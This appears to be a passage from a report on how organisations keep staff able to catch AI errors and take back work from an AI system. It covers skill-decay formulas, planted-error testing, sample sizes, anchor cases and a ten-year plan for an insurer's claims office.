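The managers in this model foresee the loss of skill and accept it, because the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors over the long run, compared with 15.0% for the one with the worst. The organisation with the best checker does worse only during interruptions, when it misses 41.3% compared with 23.0%. An organisation that wants its staff to find at least half of all errors even during an interruption therefore has to set that as a separate requirement. In the simulation, this requirement adds about 15% to the costs of the organisation with the best checker.

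*The Institutional Window* (2026) goes further and derives how much work people must do to keep their skill from declining:

minimum share of cases = *γ* / (*φπ* + *γ*)

where *π* is how often the AI fails, *φ* is how fast people learn and *γ* is how fast they forget. If people learn and forget at the same speed, they must work on 91% of cases when the AI fails 10% of the time, and 99% when it fails 1% of the time. These figures are so high because the model assumes that people learn only from cases in which the AI fails. If checking a correct answer taught people half as much, the 91% would drop to 65%. A clerk who settles a claim before seeing the AI's answer presumably learns something either way, so the formula is a poor guide to how much practice to require. It does give a reason not to count approvals of AI output as practice.

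### How much skill to hold in reserve

A plan to retrain staff after the AI fails does nothing for the decisions they must make before the training takes effect. Gan and Gan's example has a required capability of 1, a loss of 10% each period and training that first counts four periods after the interruption begins. Staff who start at exactly 1 fall to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 over the next three periods. To remain at 1 or above, they must start at 1 / 0.9³, or 1.372. In general,

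starting capability ≥ required capability / *q*^(*L* − 1)

where *q* is the share of capability that survives each period and *L* is the number of periods before new training counts.

Capability here means the square of unaided *d′*, minus the score of people without the specific training, which is 0.25 in the example. Finding 90% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate requires a capability of 2.926² − 0.25, or 8.31. With the same rate of loss and the same delay, staff would have to start at 11.4, or about 96% of errors found. A department that scores exactly 90% on test day would fall short before help arrived.

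The reserve can be smaller if trainees are already on their way, or if working without the checker restores some skill. It probably would in claims work, where an interruption would give clerks plenty of practice. Staff can also detect more errors by querying more cases, but they will then query more correct ones too. In the simulation, allowing staff to query 20% of correct cases instead of 5% raises detection at the start of an interruption from 21.5% to 50.6%.

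### A baseline before deployment

An organisation should run its first test before deploying the AI, so that it has the earlier scores the study of 747 pilots lacked. Gan and Gan also suggest giving the tool to teams in a random order. The teams still waiting for it then provide a comparison, since a change in the law or a busy season affects them too.

An organisation that has already deployed its AI can recover part of the baseline from its archive. Outside examiners can recheck a random sample of cases that staff completed before deployment and count the mistakes. This measures how accurately staff did the work themselves, but not how well they could find errors made by others.

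### Planting errors

Seeded errors, known mistakes planted in otherwise checked material, let an organisation test people on problems as rare as the cancers in the Polish colonoscopies.

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which mainly serves the city's police, has planted invented cases among its real ones since 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the laboratory had submitted 973 of them by the end of 2018. Analysts completed 901, all satisfactorily, and recognised 51 as tests. The clues included handwriting on some forms that was too neat for a police officer's, and fingerprints on a crowbar where nobody would normally hold it. To encourage analysts to report the tests they spotted, the laboratory gave them a gift card for each correct guess and charged them $1 for a wrong one.

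Disguising the tests is probably worth the effort. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors on disguised samples than on declared ones. But a perfect result on 901 cases makes a decline hard to detect, because analysts could get much worse at difficult cases without failing an easy one. An organisation therefore needs planted errors that its staff sometimes miss.

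Airports plant fake threats by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied a European airport where security officers detected 88% of these images. In the European Union, officers who fall below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening. When 51 officers rated a sample of 600 images, they judged 34% to have a visible flaw or show an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Officers may therefore have detected some of the images by recognising them as fakes. Similarly, if an insurer planted only fraudulent claims for round sums, reviewers might catch them by noticing the round sums.

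The share of planted errors also affects how many of them people catch. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage task in which people missed four times as many targets when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled results from 29 publications and found that rarity makes people much more reluctant to report a target but has no consistent effect on *d′*. Telling people after every case whether they were right strengthened this reluctance. The clerk who finds 90% of errors in a test where half the claims are faulty might find only 73% in daily work, with no loss of ability. An organisation should therefore keep both the share of planted errors and the timing of feedback the same every year.

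Planting errors can also improve the skill it is meant to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to search for rare letters on a screen. The students found more of them when the experiment included extra targets, but mainly when these matched the letters they were looking for. Planting duplicate invoices every month would probably make clerks better at spotting duplicates but not forged receipts. This is cheap training, but the insurer should reserve some types of error for the yearly test.

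### How many cases a test needs

Suppose staff find 80% of planted errors this year. The number of errors needed in each of two years, for an 80% chance of detecting a decline, depends on its size:

| Hit rate falls from 80% to | Planted errors needed in each year |
|---|---|
| 60% | About 80 |
| 70% | About 290 |
| 75% | About 1,100 |

These numbers are sufficient only if the false-alarm rate has not changed. The organisation would need about 1,000 faulty and 1,000 correct cases in each year to detect the fall from 80% to 70% with *d′*, at a steady 5% false-alarm rate. False alarms are rare, so measuring their rate precisely takes many correct cases. Gan and Gan calculate that *d′* has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 0.25 in a test with 100 cases of each kind. Adding 300 correct cases reduces it to 0.16.

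A long series makes up for some of this. With 300 planted errors a year, a comparison of two years can detect a fall of about 10 points. A straight line fitted to ten yearly results can detect a steady fall of about 7 points over the whole period. Both figures are optimistic because each clerk tends to repeat the same kinds of mistake, so 300 answers from ten clerks contain less information than 300 answers from 300 clerks.

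As with the Polish doctors, scores for individuals are much less reliable. If each of ten clerks checks 30 planted errors, a score of 80% for one clerk has a margin of error of about 14 points. The office can use such a test to judge itself, but it shouldn't judge a clerk by one year's result.

### Keeping the scores comparable

British breast screening has one of the longest-running programmes of this kind. Everyone who reads screening mammograms must take part in PERFORMS, which issues sets of 60 cases twice a year, according to Chen, James and colleagues in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023* (2023). The organisers have also matched the test results of 447 readers with three years of their screening records, as Chen, James and colleagues report in *British Society of Breast Radiology* (2019). Readers who detected many cancers in practice scored higher on the test than those who detected few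 cancers and recalled many healthy women. An insurer could compare its clerks' test scores with their complaints and reopened claims in the same way. If clerks with high scores had as many of these as clerks with low scores, the test would not be measuring how well they do the job.

Mixing old cases with new ones can reveal leaked answers. It also helps show whether one year's set was harder than the next, which is why the school test PISA carries over some questions from round to round. The old cases, called anchor cases, stay the same every year. If scores fall on the new cases but hold steady on the anchors, the new cases were probably harder. If scores fall on both, staff have probably got worse.

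Anchors eventually go out of date, and replacing them all at once would break the series. The organisation should use old and new anchors together for a year. If staff score 80% on the old anchors and 72% on the new ones during that year, then 74% on the new ones a year later is roughly equal to 82% on the old scale. Adding 8 points works only for small changes, so a careful organisation would adjust in units of *d′*.

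Changing a test's purpose also means that new scores can't be compared with earlier ones. In October 2021, PERFORMS offered an optional set designed to help readers avoid unnecessary recalls, which had been increasing. The set was a sensible response, but its scores don't belong on the same graph as scores on ordinary sets.

Old cases remain useful if the organisation keeps them complete. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* describes how an AI system in 2023 read the same 600 cases that people had read in ten PERFORMS sets since 2012. An insurer with a similar archive could test each new AI model and each new group of recruits on claims its clerks had checked years earlier.

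### When staff, work and AI change

Turnover can lower the average even if nobody gets worse, as in the clinic with retiring doctors. The gap between newcomers and veterans can be large. On one PERFORMS set, 59 newcomers detected 72% of the cancers and 726 experienced readers detected 86%, according to Chen in *British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting 2016*. An organisation should report the two groups separately and follow each year's recruits as they gain experience. Recruits who are merely inexperienced should catch up, but those who have always worked with AI may not.

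Turnover may also change who gets to practise. In the model in *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026), a firm that values skill only as a fallback gives the most practice to its least skilled workers, who have the most to gain. If workers can leave for a rival, the firm may switch to the most skilled of those who fall below the AI's standard, because they care most about a job that builds their skills. An average across workers could hide this switch, which is another reason to keep individual records.

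The work will change over ten years, and the old way of doing it may stop being possible. Suppose the insurer starts selling policies whose payouts depend on thousands of sensor readings from a car. A clerk with a paper form couldn't settle such a claim, however well she remembered the old procedure. The test should therefore measure whether people can do the current work without the AI, by any available method. If no such method exists, the insurer should record that people are no longer a realistic reversion target for those claims, and plan to fall back on older software or stop selling the policies.

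As the AI improves, it will make different mistakes, so some planted errors should come from recent failures of the current model. Cheaper processing may also bring in more work. If the claims office's volume grows by 10% a year from 3,000 claims a day, it will reach about 7,070 a day in the tenth year, and the share that ten clerks can handle will fall from 6.7% to 2.8%. With the original assumptions about hiring and training, the time to return all the work to people will then rise from nine months to 20, even if the clerks' test scores never change.

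### Timed exercises at real volume

To test whether clerks can handle the volume of claims as well as whether they have the skill, the claims office needs to take the AI away from some of them and give them the workload they would face if everyone lost it. That would be 300 new claims a day for each of the ten clerks, who can each settle about 20 a day.

For one week a year, two randomly chosen clerks could work under these conditions. They would fall far behind, so the exercise would mainly test how they choose which claims to settle first and whether other departments can process the results. The office should record the time from the order to the first correctly settled claim, the number settled to the required standard each day, and the age of the oldest urgent claim. The AI can keep settling the originals while the clerks work on copies, so no customer waits, but this makes the exercise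 easier than a real withdrawal, when angry customers would ring up.

A week's exercise doesn't test hiring, the slowest part of the office's return to full volume. The office can time that with ordinary recruits, by training two replacements a year without AI and recording how many weeks each takes to meet the standard. The measured figure would then replace the assumed three months. Gan and Gan likewise recommend using trainees' time to competence to estimate the delay in the reserve calculation.

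### The cost, and skills that can go

The Houston laboratory has unusually good records of the time and money spent on planting errors. HFSC's *Board Packet 01.9.26* (2026) reports that the programme had reached 4,078 blind cases by its tenth anniversary and had spent roughly 5,000 hours creating the evidence. That is about 1.2 hours per case. Hundl and colleagues estimate that running such a programme takes at least two full-time staff. Supplies for the blood-testing section, by far the most expensive, cost almost $29,000 in 2018. Planted insurance claims need no blood samples, so they should be cheaper.

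The time the test takes varies greatly between jobs. A radiologist takes about two hours to read sixty mammograms, according to *Radiologist Self-training*, which describes an Australian scheme. A clerk would take three days to process sixty insurance claims.

Some practice takes very little effort. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes a cancer doctor who plans at least one radiotherapy treatment a week without AI, and a physicist who started a weekly bet in which colleagues predict the AI's plan before running it, with a coffee for the closest guess. These habits may well preserve skill, but they don't produce scores that an organisation could compare over the years.

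Even a little practice is wasted on a skill that nobody will need. Gan and Gan find no general case for maximising the human share of work. An organisation may need little or no human reserve if it can safely delay a decision, suspend the service or use a second checker. The insurer could leave a claim for a scratched bumper for a month, but not a claim from a family whose house had burned down. It should test its clerks on urgent housing claims every year and could stop testing them on bumpers. Skills that people can relearn in two weeks also need less protection than those that took AccComp's accountants two years.

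Losing the ability to recognise bad AI output is more serious, because the insurer might then not find out that it had a reason to withdraw the system. A second AI could do some of the checking, provided it doesn't share the first one's faults.

### Ten years at the claims office

Suppose the claims office starts its programme in 2027. It can no longer test its fifty original clerks before deployment, so it has to use the first year's results as a late baseline.

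Every year, each of the ten clerks checks 60 claims without AI, half of them with planted errors. Twenty of the 60 are anchors and 40 are new. Two clerks take part in the week-long exercise, and the office times two recruits who replace people leaving. People from outside the office choose the cases and mark the answers. Some years also include larger checks:

| Year | Additional work |
|---|---|
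| 2027 | Recheck 600 claims settled before the AI arrived. Set a standard of 90% of errors found at 5% false alarms, and a target of 1,000 claims a day within four months |
| 2028 | Compare test scores with complaints and reopened claims |
| 2029 | All ten clerks work without the AI for a week |
| 2030 | Use old and new anchors side by side |
| 2031 | Decide which types of claim still need a human fallback |
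| 2032 | Repeat the week with all ten clerks. Time a trial move to another AI supplier |
| 2033 | Have new examiners re-mark a sample of old answers, in case marking has become stricter or more lenient |
| 2034 | Use old and new anchors side by side again |
| 2035 | Repeat the week with all ten clerks |
| 2036 | Analyse the ten-year trend and review the standard |

In an ordinary year, the clerks spend 240 hours on the test and 80 on the exercise. Writing 40 new cases at Houston's rate takes about 50 hours, and marking 600 answers at five minutes each takes another 50. The total of 420 hours is about 2% of the ten clerks' working time. Each week-long exercise with the whole office adds 320 hours. The recruits cost little extra, since the office would have had to hire replacements anyway.

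The insurer should decide in 2027 what it will do about bad results. If clerks find fewer than 90% of errors, they get more practice time. If recruits take six months to train instead of three, the insurer must hire earlier or accept that reverting will take longer. If claims grow by 10% a year, the target of 1,000 a day will cover a seventh of the work by 2036. At the 2031 and 2036 reviews, the insurer should therefore either raise the target and pay for the staff to meet it, or list the claims it would stop handling if it lost the AI.
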